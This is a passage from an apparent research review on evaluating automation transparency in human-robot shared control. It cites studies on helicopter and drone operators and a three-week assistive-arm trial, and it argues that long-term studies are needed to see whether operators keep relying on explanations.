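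Operators' ratings are still necessary for things that only they can report, such as agency or frustration, but are less reliable as a measure of awareness. In an experiment on a pilot's control of helicopters and drones, included in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, transparency improved people's answers to factual questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness.

Finally, people should use the system for long enough to get used to it. In an experiment by Collier and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks with either manual control or full automation. Automation took significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Hardly anyone has studied reliance on explanations for that long. An operator may read every message in the first session but stop looking by the tenth, after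 the system has guessed correctly hundreds of times. A wrong guess in the tenth session would show whether the explanation still helps the operator catch it.
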